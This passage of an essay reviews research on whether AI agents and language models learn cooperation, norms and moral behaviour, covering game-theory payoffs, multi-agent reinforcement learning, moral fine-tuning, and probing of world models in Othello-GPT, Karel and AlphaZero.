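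A harsher strategy makes the mathematics simpler. Suppose each player cooperates until the other defects, and from then on always defects. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a player gives to the next round compared with the present one. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two options are worth:

- cooperating throughout: 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + … = 3/(1 − *w*)
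- defecting now: 5 + *w* + *w*² + … = 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* ≥ 1/2. Defecting gains 2 points once and loses 2 in every later round, so the threat works if there is at least an even chance of another round after each one.

Tit for Tat is more forgiving, so it needs players who care more about the future. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is worth 5/(1 − *w*²). Steady cooperation does at least as well only if *w* is at least 2/3.

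Repetition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by changing alone, however much they care about the future. The threat of permanent defection can also hold an unfair arrangement in place. Suppose Ann always cooperates, Ben defects in every third round, and both know that any other move will bring permanent defection. Ann averages 2 points a round and Ben nearly 3.7. If Ann rebelled, she would get only 1 a round from then on, so she puts up with the arrangement if she cares enough about later rounds. Many human customs have probably lasted because people in Ann's position put up with them, and their survival isn't evidence that they are just.

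### Learning to cooperate and to fight

In a payoff table, cooperating is a single move, but in life people also have to learn how to do it. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) showed in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that having to learn how to cooperate changes the results. They built two small grid worlds, each with two agents. Each agent had its own neural network, saw only the nearby part of the grid, and learned by trial and error which steps and turns brought rewards.

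In the first world, Gathering, an agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and apples grow back after a while. Agents can also fire a beam. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a time, which earns the shooter no points but leaves it all the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or removals lasted longer. In the second world, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger the bonus for hunting together, the more often they did so. Sometimes the wolves met first and then hunted, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

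Leibo and colleagues then matched peaceful agents against aggressive ones and recorded their average rewards in a payoff table. Many of these tables were Prisoner's Dilemmas in both games, but larger networks made agents fight more in Gathering and cooperate more in Wolfpack. The extra capacity helped agents learn the more difficult behaviour in each game. Aiming a beam at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, while hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. Greater ability therefore does not by itself lead to cooperation, even in games where cooperation would leave everyone better off.

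Surprisingly, agents that gave more weight to the future defected more in both of these worlds, even though caring about the future supports cooperation in the calculation above. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting a rival helps an agent only later, when the apples grow back. The agents also chose each action based only on what they could see at that moment, so they could not remember past defections and keep retaliating for them.

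### Learning to enforce a rule

Punishment by bystanders can enforce a rule without relying on the victim's memory. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn to punish and to obey. They trained populations of 12 agents, with 8 at a time foraging for coloured berries. The agents started with random networks and no concept of a norm. They received only the pixels around them and their rewards.

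Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous. An agent that eats one gets only 1 point per berry starting 100 steps later. By then the agent has usually eaten many other berries, so it is hard to learn which one caused the harm. Agents can also zap each other with a beam. The target loses 35 points, and the shooter normally loses 20.

The experiment compared three versions of this world. The first had no rule. In the second, eating a pink berry was taboo, and an agent that ate one changed colour, which the other agents could see but it could not. An agent that zapped a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20. In the third, eating a harmless berry was taboo as well, a rule that Köster and colleagues call "silly".

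Agents learned to avoid the poisonous berries only when a rule made them taboo. They learned in a regular order, first to stop zapping unmarked agents, then to zap marked ones reliably, and finally to leave the taboo berries alone. They could learn from the punishment because it came soon after the mistake, while the poisoning was delayed.

The silly rule also helped. In the middle stages of training, groups with two taboos earned more points than groups with one, even though the extra taboo was pointless and each punishment reduced the group's total by 20 points. The groups with two taboos had more offenders to practise punishing, so they learned to enforce rules sooner, and their members then learned to avoid the poison sooner. Köster and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment without any taboo, in which agents learned to take turns cleaning a river, as human players did.

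At various points in training, the researchers also put agents alone in a room with one berry. Agents from the two-taboo groups tended to leave both kinds of taboo berry alone, although nobody was there to punish them. The agents were not learning during the test, so they could not discover that the punishments had stopped. Their behavior may therefore show learned avoidance rather than a conscience, just as a rat that has learned to avoid an electrified lever will keep avoiding it for a while after someone cuts the power.

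Köster and colleagues, rather than the agents, chose which berries were taboo, made offenders change colour, and rewarded the others for punishing them. The agents learned to enforce and obey the rules, and did so equally well for a rule that kept them healthy and for one that had no effect on their health. This shows that models trained without human text can learn compliance and enforcement from pixels and points, but it leaves open where the content of a norm could come from.

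### Putting the morality into the reward

A more direct approach is to reward moral behaviour itself. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, did this with Gemma2-2b-it, a small language model that had already learned from human text. The model played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma for 1,000 training episodes, against either Tit for Tat or another copy of itself that was also being trained. The prompt showed the payoffs and the previous round, with the moves named "action1" and "action2" so that the model couldn't rely on what it had read about cooperation.

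One of the rewards included a penalty for defecting against an opponent who had cooperated in the previous round. How large must such a penalty be? Call it ξ and take the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. After a round in which the opponent cooperated, the player's options are:

| Opponent's move now | Player cooperates | Player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 5 − ξ |
| Defects | 0 | 1 − ξ |

Before the penalty, defecting earns 2 points more than cooperating in the first row and 1 more in the second. If the penalty ξ is more than 2, cooperating is better in both rows, even if the players will never meet again. If the opponent defected last time, there is no penalty and defecting is still better. Tennant and colleagues used payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, with which defecting gains 1 point in either row, so any penalty above 1 would have been enough, and they set it at 3.

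They tried four main rewards: the player's own points, the penalty alone, the points with the penalty, and the two players' total points, which they call utilitarian. The model trained on its own points learned to defect almost always. Against Tit for Tat, this is a poor strategy even for a selfish player, since it earns 1 point a round where cooperation would earn 3. Training seems to have rewarded each choice only with that round's points, so the model could not learn that defecting would lose it points later. With the penalty alone, the model almost never defected against a cooperator. It also learned to cooperate in general, although the penalty did not apply to defecting against a defector. With the utilitarian reward, it learned to cooperate with Tit for Tat.

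To test whether what the models had learned applied elsewhere, Tennant and colleagues had them play four other two-player games with new names for the moves. The models trained on the penalty still almost never defected against a cooperator. The utilitarian models did worse. In one game, each player gets 4 if both choose the move labelled "defect" in the researchers' table and 1 if both choose "cooperate", so the greatest total comes from defecting together. The utilitarian models cooperated anyway, because they had learned a habit that produces the highest total in the Prisoner's Dilemma rather than the aim of producing the highest total.

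Other checks suggest that the habit was even more superficial. When the researchers swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the selfish model appeared very moral and the moral models got worse, because each kept choosing the same label. Reversing the order of both the rows and the columns of the payoff table had a similar effect. When a prompt replaced the table with a choice between cleaning the house with a flatmate and leaving the flatmate to do it alone, the models' choices moved closer to chance, though the morally trained models still leaned towards helping. *MoralReason* (2025) makes the related criticism that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the training generalised.

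These failures are a practical version of the relabelling problem. The order of the moves in the table greatly affected the fine-tuned model's choices, though it would make no difference to a player who understands why betrayal is wrong.

### Rewarding the reasoning

If rewarding moves teaches a model only to prefer certain moves, training could reward the reasons behind them instead. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, had three larger language models play the repeated dilemma against Tit for Tat. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored their reasoning from 0 to 4, giving credit for good moral reasons that matched the chosen move. Singh then tested the models on short stories that each offer four choices. In one, a poor family cannot pay for a sick child's medicine while a wealthy customer waits impatiently. Each choice has a score for how harmful, deceptive,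 manipulative, selfish or unfair it is, and lower is better.

The main question was whether the model would still behave well when told to take on a different persona. The table gives results for the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, on 205 stories. The trained versions shown were also trained on some instructions of this kind.

| Reward during training | Score as itself | Average rise under other personas |
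|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.060 | 0.175 |
| Random scores | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Points plus a moral score for the move | 0.041 | 0.045 |
| Points plus a moral score for the reasoning | 0.045 | 0.030 |

So the model's conduct mostly held. The results with random scores show that further training alone, or getting used to the personas, would not have had this effect. In a smaller test on 30 stories, training on the game's own points also did almost nothing. The average rise was 0.153, compared with 0.162 for the untrained model. The model became more steadfast only when the reward included a moral score.

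Even after training on moral reasoning, the model did much worse when it had to play a well-known fictional character. Its score rose from its usual 0.045 to 0.167, though this was still better than the untrained model's 0.280. After moral training with either kind of moral score, the 27B model's accuracy also fell from 78% to 66.5% on 200 questions about whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. This makes it hard to argue that the model behaved better in the stories because it had come to understand right and wrong more deeply.

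It is also unclear what the model learned from the game. Before this training, it already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds, so there was little bad conduct to correct. Singh did not check the judge's scores against human moral judgements and warns that the model may have learned to write what this judge scores highly. The judge had learned from human writing, so any ethical content the model learned from these scores came originally from people.

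### Strategy, or the designer's ethics

A critic can say that none of these agents has any ethics. Each cooperates either because cooperation benefits it, which is strategy, or because a designer chose rewards that favor cooperation, in which case the ethics are the designer's.

It is often impossible to tell from conduct alone whether cooperation is strategic. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull describe a moral type of player, *homo moralis*, who partly asks Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted the same way. This player gives weight *k* to the payoff they would get if the other player copied them, and weight 1 − *k* to the payoff they actually get. Against a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*. The player therefore cooperates if 3 ≥ 5 − 4*k*, which is the same inequality as before with *k* in place of *w*.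 So a player who fears retaliation and one who considers what would happen if everyone did the same can behave identically for years. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) describes fine-tuning the language model GPT-4o on the choices of such a moral player and, separately, on those of a purely selfish one.

In the last round of a repeated game, a player who cooperated only for fear of retaliation defects, while a moral player still cooperates. The two also differ in how they treat those who can never retaliate. Fear of each other can keep two firms to a price-fixing deal, but it gives them no reason to spare their customers, and fear of retaliation gives nobody a reason to consider animals or people not yet born. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* notes that moral norms are often thought to be unconditional, whereas people follow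 social norms on condition that others follow or approve of them. It suggests measuring how far compliance depends on outside rewards. By that measure, an agent that has only ever obeyed rules to earn points is still far from following them as moral norms.

The complaint about designers applies to every experiment with a moral reward. Tennant and colleagues, for example, chose to penalise betraying a cooperator and set the penalty at 3 points. Ghasemi and Crowley (2025), in *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning*, object that such rewards reduce many values to one number and hide the choices behind it, and they want designers to state their value assumptions openly. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, adds that scoring outcomes already favours moral theories that judge acts purely by their consequences. In her alternative,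 a "moral judge", such as a group of stakeholders, corrects the system by giving it reasons. Her example is a delivery robot crossing a bridge from which people sometimes fall into the river. If the robot drives on while someone drowns, the judge tells it that it had a reason to stop, and it adds that reason to the ones it already has. This is more transparent than a number, but the ethics still comes from the judge.

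Swoboda and Lauwaert (2024), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?*, would not see this as a defect. They think a value's job is to rank options and guide choices, so an artificial agent can embody honesty if its decision-making ranks options by how honest they are. The source of the ranking doesn't matter, since most people got their honesty from their parents. This seems right as far as it goes, but the results with swapped labels show that Tennant's models did not rank options by how they treated the other player. The models had mostly acquired a preference for one label over another, not the value their designers had in mind.

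### Whether human norms began the same way

Defenders of the interaction view reply that critics are comparing simple agents with adult human beings. If our own norms grew out of rewards, punishments and habit, such origins can't disqualify a machine's norms. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes supports the premise about human norms. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, she argues that early compliance and enforcement in humans rest on general learning processes, not on a special faculty for norms. Much enforcement may involve nothing more sophisticated than people feeling good and being friendlier when someone behaves in a familiar way, and feeling uneasy and being less friendly when someone behaves strangely.

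If so, the berry-eaters look less like a caricature of human beings. But a simple account of norms may count too many behaviours as normative. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, a reply to Heyes, gives the example of female fruit flies, which come to prefer males of a certain colour after watching other females mate with them, so that the preference spreads and becomes a local tradition. If socially learned conformity is enough, the flies have norms. Heyes's account also includes commentary, in which people put approval and disapproval into words, and the reply discusses whether full normativity requires it. It contrasts "I do not like your behavior", which reports a feeling, with "Your behavior is inappropriate", which appeals to a standard that the other person is supposed to share.

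Punishment among people also seems to depend on that appeal. The experiment in *Punish and Voice* found that punishment increases cooperation when it comes with a message about the norm. Without one, a fine may look like spite or a price. Köster and colleagues suggest that one could also read their beam as a message that an agent has broken a norm. But the beam only takes away 35 points, and an agent can learn to avoid that loss without any idea of having done wrong.

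The agents also cannot use the beam to question a rule. Work begun by the psychologist Elliot Turiel found that young children think hitting would be wrong even if a teacher allowed it, but that breaking many school rules would be fine with permission. Children make this distinction even though they learn both kinds of rule partly through correction. The agents with two taboos had one rule that protected their health and one that did nothing, but they could not tell each other that the second was pointless. Researchers could add a channel for signals, so that agents might learn to complain about a rule as well as enforce it. To say "this rule is bad", an agent would need to combine a sign for the rule with a sign for "bad", and it would need to have learned "bad" from something other than the rules.

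## Do systems trained only on rules learn anything beyond those rules?

The views described so far disagree on four points that experiments can address: what models trained only on rules represent, whether formal training carries over to other work, why it can change a model's ethical conduct, and what would show that a model grasps an ethical word. What the models represent comes first, because a network that had not learned even the state of the game it was trained on would be unlikely to have learned anything about cruelty. A model trained only on rules could go beyond them in two ways. It might learn something that the rules settle but the training data never show, such as where a robot stands halfway through a program. It might also learn something that the rules leave open, such as what the robot is carrying and for whom.

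### Steps missing from the training data

Jin and Rinard tested the claim that a model trained only to predict the next token learns nothing about what programs do. They generated 500,000 random programs in Karel, a language with five commands for controlling a robot. They ran each program on five random grids and recorded the grids before and after, followed by the program itself. They then trained a network with 350 million parameters, starting from random weights, to predict these records token by token.

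The training records leave out every grid between the first and the last. If a program begins "step forward, turn left, step forward", its record doesn't show the grid after the robot has taken one step and turned left. Keeping track of these intermediate grids would help a system write programs that produce the right final grids.

Once the network was trained, the researchers gave it 10,000 new sets of grids, and 92.4% of the programs it wrote had the right effect on all five grids. For the first half of training, only about 10% of its programs were right, and at one stage every program it wrote was just nine "pick up a marker" commands. In the third quarter, its programs became more varied and accuracy rose to 25%. Most of the improvement came in the last quarter.

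Jin and Rinard then looked for the missing states in the network's internal activity. They recorded this activity as the network wrote each command, and trained probes to predict from it which way the robot would be facing, how far it would be from its starting point, and whether there would be an obstacle ahead. The simplest probe scored 63.2% and the most complex scored 82.3%. In the second half of training, these scores and the share of correct programs rose closely together.

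This kind of evidence is open to another explanation, because researchers train the probe on the right answers. The network might store only the starting grids and the commands so far, and the probe might learn to run the program itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard made two alternative versions of the language. In one, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the other, every command gets a new meaning, so that "step forward" turns the robot left, for example. They ran the network's programs again under the new meanings and trained new probes to read the resulting states from the same internal activity as before. If that activity contained only the starting grids and commands, a probe should learn to run the programs equally well under any of the three sets of meanings.

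| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the real meanings, which suggests that the network's activity reflects what the commands do. The large drop in the last column is hard to interpret, though, because four of the five commands turn the robot when all the meanings are changed, compared with two in the real language, and this alone makes its direction harder to track. Swapping left and right leaves the difficulty the same, so the smaller drop in that column, of 1.7 to 5.9 points, is better evidence. That drop should be small, since a robot with left and right swapped follows a mirror image of the original path unless it meets an obstacle. The difference was also absent early in training,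 when the network wrote only a few different programs, and it grew as the network learned to write correct ones.

The probes gave weaker evidence that the network plans ahead. The two-layer probe predicted the robot's state two commands later with a score of 77.3%. A baseline that used the robot's exact current state as its prediction would score 75.6%. But for the state one command later, the baseline scored higher than the probe, 83.9% to 79.2%.

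Jin and Rinard's network learned something about what code means without a built-in ability to interpret tests, which Bender and Koller had thought necessary. It processed both grids and commands simply as tokens to predict. But the relabelling problem remains. If someone reads every row of every grid from right to left, and swaps left and right in both the commands and the symbols for the robot's direction, the same records describe a mirror-image robot equally well. No network could therefore learn from them which way is left.

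### The board inside Othello-GPT

The probes that Li and colleagues used on Othello-GPT may have computed the board themselves instead of finding it in the model, a worry that *Agentic Large Language Models* raises. They misread only 1.7% of squares, but they were small neural networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* notes that linear probes for black, white and empty squares had error rates of more than 20%. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) compare the problem to finding jet streams in a climate model. Someone who knows what to look for can find them in the simulated winds, but no variable in the program represents a jet stream.

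Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg largely removed this doubt in 2023 by probing for "mine" (discs of the player about to move) and "yours" (the opponent's discs) instead of black and white. Linear probes worked very well with these categories. The categories suit the rules of Othello because a single test for legal moves, whether "mine" would trap a line of "yours", then works for both players.

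This matters because a linear probe is too simple to work out from a list of moves which discs have changed colour. For each of the three possible states of a square, it multiplies every number in the network's activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. It then picks the state with the highest total.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checks the result against a harder baseline. Part of an Othello board is easy to predict without following the game closely, since a square stays empty until somebody plays there and some discs never change colour. The paper therefore takes as its baseline the board as it would look if no disc had ever changed colour, and measures how much of the gap between the baseline's accuracy and 100% the probe closes. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99% of squares right and closed 92% of that gap.

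The same paper also reports how the network handles passes. A player with no legal move must pass, but the list of moves doesn't record this, so the network has to infer whose turn it is from the position. Its top choice was still legal 98.67% of the time after a pass, compared with 99.94% overall.

A probe can show that information is present in a network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, points out that showing use takes an intervention, such as when Li and colleagues altered the network's internal representation of the board and its predicted moves changed to match. Some of the altered boards could never occur in a legal game, yet the predictions still matched. This is hard to explain if the network had only memorised which moves tend to follow which.

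Nanda and his colleagues found that the network seemed to rely less on its internal board in the last few moves, when so few squares are left that a simpler method may be enough. There is also some doubt about whether the network represents the board's layout. When Beckmann and Queloz plotted the directions that the linear probes had found for the 64 squares, neighbouring squares ended up next to each other in rough rows and columns. But they did not test whether the network uses this arrangement, and Li and colleagues had seen a fainter version of it in probes that never had access to the network, so the method may produce some of the pattern.

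### What a network learns next

Researchers use probes and interventions to study a network on the task it was trained for. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a network has to learn a new task. A few examples always fit many patterns, so the pattern a learner chooses reveals its assumptions, which researchers call its inductive bias. For example, an astronomer who sees a new comet three times will assume that it moves under gravity, which rules out most of the curves that pass through the three points.

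Their simplest example is a marker that moves along a line of five positions, starting at position 1. The network receives strings of instructions, where R means move right, L left and S stay. "R R L" and "R S S" both lead to position 2, and "R R S" leads to position 3. After the network has learned to predict such strings, the researchers assign each position a label, 0 or 1, by coin toss, and train the network further on 100 labelled strings. If its inductive bias is towards positions, it should give "R R L" and "R S S" the same label.

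The researchers repeat this with 100 sets of labels. Write φ(x) for the state that a string x leads to, and m(x) for the label that the network gives it. The two measures are

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′) given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

R-IB measures how far the network respects states, meaning it treats strings alike when they lead to the same state. D-IB measures how far it distinguishes states, meaning it treats strings differently when they lead to different states. Both scores are needed because a network that labelled every string 1 would respect states perfectly but distinguish none of them. Vafa and colleagues rescaled the scores so that 0 means no better than an uninformative model and 1 means perfect.

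For Othello, the strings are openings and the state is the whole board. A network could do well just by detecting that two openings contain the same moves, so the researchers used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders. They compared networks that had learned to predict Othello moves with networks that started the labelling task from random weights. The table shows three of the five types of network they tested.

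| Network | R-IB without Othello training | R-IB with it | D-IB without Othello training | D-IB with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |
| LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |

Learning Othello made four of the five model types better at treating equivalent openings alike, but it made all five worse at telling different boards apart. The transformer, Othello-GPT's type, improved on neither measure.

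Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were failing to distinguish boards that allow the same next moves. Two boards can differ in a disc that no legal move currently depends on, and that difference is irrelevant to predicting the next move. The results supported this, since the networks were more likely to give two different boards the same label if they had the same legal moves. When the researchers retrained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves.

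### From orbits to gravity

The results for planets were even worse. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, in which Newton's laws determined every position. It predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force between a planet and its sun, which by Newton's law is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

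To find the force law the network had learned, they used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. For one sample of solar systems, the program returned a force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. For four other samples it returned four other formulas, none of them Newton's. A simpler learner given the true masses and positions recovered the correct law every time. The network could predict where planets would be, as Johannes Kepler did in the seventeenth century from the shapes of their orbits, but it had not learned the law Newton later used to explain those shapes.

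Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the design of the network. It divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and began with an unrelated random code for each, so the codes for neighbouring points were no more alike than those for distant points. After training, the codes still formed only a rough map of space, so the network couldn't measure the distances it needed to compute the force. Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that it would learn to handle its own small errors. They then varied how many past positions it received. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the path, as Kepler did, but with a very short one, its internal activity came to represent forces.

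The length of the history matters because of how motion works. Over a short time step Δt, a planet at position **r** with acceleration **a** moves so that

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + **a**(t)Δt²

The first two terms on the right continue the planet's last step in a straight line at the same speed. The third adds the bend caused by gravity. A network given only the last couple of positions has no long curve to extend, so it has to compute the bend.

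Training on prediction can lead a network to the underlying law, at least in this case. But the researchers knew which law they wanted and chose a design that made it easier to find. Freeborn gives a similar example using Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars, which Kepler used. A network that only fitted Mars's position in the sky over time could not represent the shape of the orbit. A network with elliptical orbits built into its design estimated the orbit's eccentricity, a measure of how far it departs from a circle, at 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. It is much less clear what a designer should build into a network meant to learn about fairness.

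### How both sets of findings can be true

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies used different standards of success. Vafa and colleagues counted a reconstructed board as correct only if every square matched. By that standard, a probe that gets 99% of squares right will get only about half of whole boards right if its errors are independent, since 0.99^64 is about 0.53.

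Researchers also use "world model" in different senses. According to *MetaOthello* (2026), recent work has converged on the definition that a network has a world model if one can reconstruct the state behind the data from the network's internal activity. Othello-GPT meets this definition. Vafa and colleagues also require the state to guide how the network learns new tasks.

A network can easily have an accurate internal board and still not use it to learn a new task. Othello-GPT's training rewarded only legal moves, and tracking the board helped the network find them. It could therefore work out the board in its middle layers and pass on little more than the legal moves to its output. If researchers then retrain it on 100 examples of a new task, the network may find it easiest to build on the legal moves. Nobody has shown that exactly this happens, but it would explain why networks with an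 accurate internal board still confuse different boards that allow the same moves.

The internal board may also be the product of many narrow rules. Vafa and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis which concluded that Othello-GPT had learned a "bag of heuristics". Freeborn calls this kind of achievement "fractured understanding". The understanding is real because the network tracks genuine regularities, but few general principles connect its parts. Such a collection of rules could produce a good internal board in ordinary games and still be a poor basis for learning anything else.

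Networks sometimes learn a single general method instead of a patchwork. Beckmann and Queloz describe an experiment in which Nanda and others trained a small network to add numbers on a circle of 113, like a clock with 113 hours. On this clock 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is one full turn and 13 more. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on all the others. After around 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the others right. The researchers examined its workings and found that it turned each number into an angle and combined the two rotations, a method that works for every pair. The training penalised large parameters, so memorising thousands of separate sums incurred a larger penalty. Freeborn, who repeated the experiment, notes that without such a penalty the network goes on memorising indefinitely.

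A model trained only on rules can therefore learn a good deal of formal semantics. Jin and Rinard's network learned to represent states that its training data never showed, and Othello-GPT both represents and uses such states. How much a model learns, and how well that learning generalizes, depends on what its training rewards and how simple the underlying rule is.

### Concepts nobody taught AlphaZero

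Othello-GPT only had to find legal moves, but AlphaZero had to win at chess, which takes ideas that are not in the rules, such as an exposed king or a well-placed knight. Tom McGrath and colleagues found in 2022 that AlphaZero's network had developed human-like chess concepts. It had learned only by playing against itself, so it could not have learned them from human games or chess books.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, went on to look for concepts that human players lack. They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, as in the work on linear probes. Their method had four steps:

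1. They searched for directions associated with AlphaZero's plans, preferring directions that involve as few parts of the network as possible.
2. They kept a direction only if it carried information that was present in the network's activity on AlphaZero's own games but missing from its activity on human games.
3. They tried to teach each concept to another AI system that did not have it, and kept the concepts that helped that system to choose moves.
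4. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave them to four leading grandmasters.

In one of the positions, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup its pieces on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves in some of the puzzles, all four grandmasters got better at finding its moves in others that used the same concepts. Four people is a very small sample, but they were among the best players in the world, and their comments suggested that they understood the plans and had not just memorised moves.

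This is good evidence that a model trained only on rules can learn something beyond them, in the sense that it can form concepts that appear nowhere in the rules, including some that centuries of human play had missed. But the rules still determine whether regrouping the pieces leads to a win, even if no one had worked it out. Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because a new idea is much easier to check there than in medicine. By contrast, no calculation from the rules of chess could confirm or refute a new concept of cruelty.

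### What the rules leave open

The term "world model" can make these results sound broader than they are, because Othello-GPT's "world" is only a program that chooses legal moves at random. In 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models, and connected this with a qualified claim that they understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) replies that the experiments show a representation of the board that helps to predict moves, and that calling it a world model does not show that the system understands anything else.

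Yuan and Søgaard go further and present their results as a counterexample to Harnad and to Bender and Koller. They say a model trained only on moves can identify the right board positions without ever seeing moves paired with positions. Their method looks for a transformation that aligns the internal activity of two networks, without using any information about which states correspond. After alignment, similarity on random games ranged from 73% to 97%, depending on the pair of networks. These scores suggest that quite different networks learn much the same structure, but they compare the networks only with one another, not with a board.

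Even a perfect match between the network's states and a board would only be a match in structure (an isomorphism). Supporters and opponents of the grounding view can both accept this. Someone could match the same states equally well to a half-turned board, or to a tray of bottle caps. In Freeborn's terms, a model is about a particular thing only through "bridge principles", such as the convention that a certain token stands for a certain square. People supplied that convention for Othello-GPT. On the view that training history gives internal states their content, these states are about a simulated board, which is still part of the game. No probe, however good its controls, could show more than a match in structure, because identical records of games on wooden boards would have produced the same network from the same starting weights.

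The work on inductive bias suggests a further limit. The networks blurred the differences between boards that had the same legal moves. If a network tends to lose distinctions that its own rules define, there is little reason to expect it to draw distinctions that the rules don't define and the score doesn't reflect, such as whether a move was fair.

A network can learn something beyond the rules only if its training data reflects it. Games between people are an obvious source of such data. Beckmann and Queloz describe how Li and colleagues mapped the squares that most influenced a network's choice of move. In a network trained on random games, the important squares were only those that made the move legal. In one trained on championship games, distant squares mattered too, as they do to expert players. Adam Karvonen reported in 2024 that a language model trained on records of human chess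 games tracked the board and also estimated how skilled the players were. The rules of chess don't determine a player's skill, so this model learned something beyond the rules from game records alone.

A convincing demonstration would combine the controls from the earlier experiments. A probe would have to read the outside fact from the trained network, but not from an untrained network or one trained on random legal games. Altering the corresponding activity would have to change the network's predictions in the way the fact implies. The fact would also have to be about something other than play. Skill at chess would not qualify, because it is defined by results in chess and a network could represent it simply as a tendency to make stronger moves.

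Kindness might leave traces in the same way. Suppose some strong players deliberately make weak moves against nervous beginners. A network trained on their games could learn to predict these moves, and a probe might identify the games that contain them. But a player bribed to lose might make the same moves, and the network would have no basis for distinguishing kindness from bribery.

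## Does training on checkable tasks improve work that has no checkable answer?

Human writing distinguishes kindness from bribery, even if game records do not. Formal training might therefore do more for ethics when combined with training on text. Researchers have tried putting the formal training first and putting it second. Practice on brackets or logic could help a model learn more from the text that follows, and practice on mathematics could help a model already trained on a lot of text make better use of it.

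### Brackets before English

In *Learning Music Helps You Read*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020) trained networks on music or Java code and then tested them on human language. The early training improved their results. Since the music and code shared no vocabulary with the test language, some kind of structure must have helped.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, used an even barer kind of data, sequences made up only of brackets. Every opening bracket must eventually meet a closing one of the same type, but pairs may cross, as in `( [ ) ]`. They trained a network with a billion parameters briefly on such sequences and then on web text. A network that read only web text used 1.63 billion tokens, and the one that started with brackets predicted text equally well after 1.10 billion tokens in total. The saving is

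1 − 1.10/1.63 ≈ 33%

The brackets made up about 0.03 billion of those tokens, so each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. In smaller networks, starting with random strings made later learning worse. Sequences that copied the frequencies of single brackets, pairs and triples, but not the matching rule, worked less well than the real ones.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether the network still used what it had learned from brackets after it was trained on English. They studied its attention heads, the parts that use information from earlier tokens. After the bracket training, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for brackets. After the English training, they switched off the other half, and the network predicted text better than it did with a random half switched off. The heads that had matched brackets now helped process English sentences, mainly their syntax.

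Word meanings can't carry over from formal training. The clearest example is *Logic Before Language* by Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), who trained a network on formal proofs before text. A typical proof step goes from "P → Q" and "P" to "Q". They renamed the symbols at random in copies of each proof, so the network could rely only on patterns that survive renaming. Before the text training, they discarded everything the network had learned about individual symbols and gave each English token a random code. This applies the relabelling argument to training, since nothing about what a symbol stood for could have reached the text training.

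Early symbolic training still helped the network, which reached 80% average accuracy on 17 language tasks after 36 billion fewer tokens of text than an ordinary network, and finished at 87.4% compared with the ordinary network's 77.3%. But Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one network with early symbolic training had reached 80%, which may favour such networks. The improvement in plain text prediction was about 1%.

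### Whether the savings last

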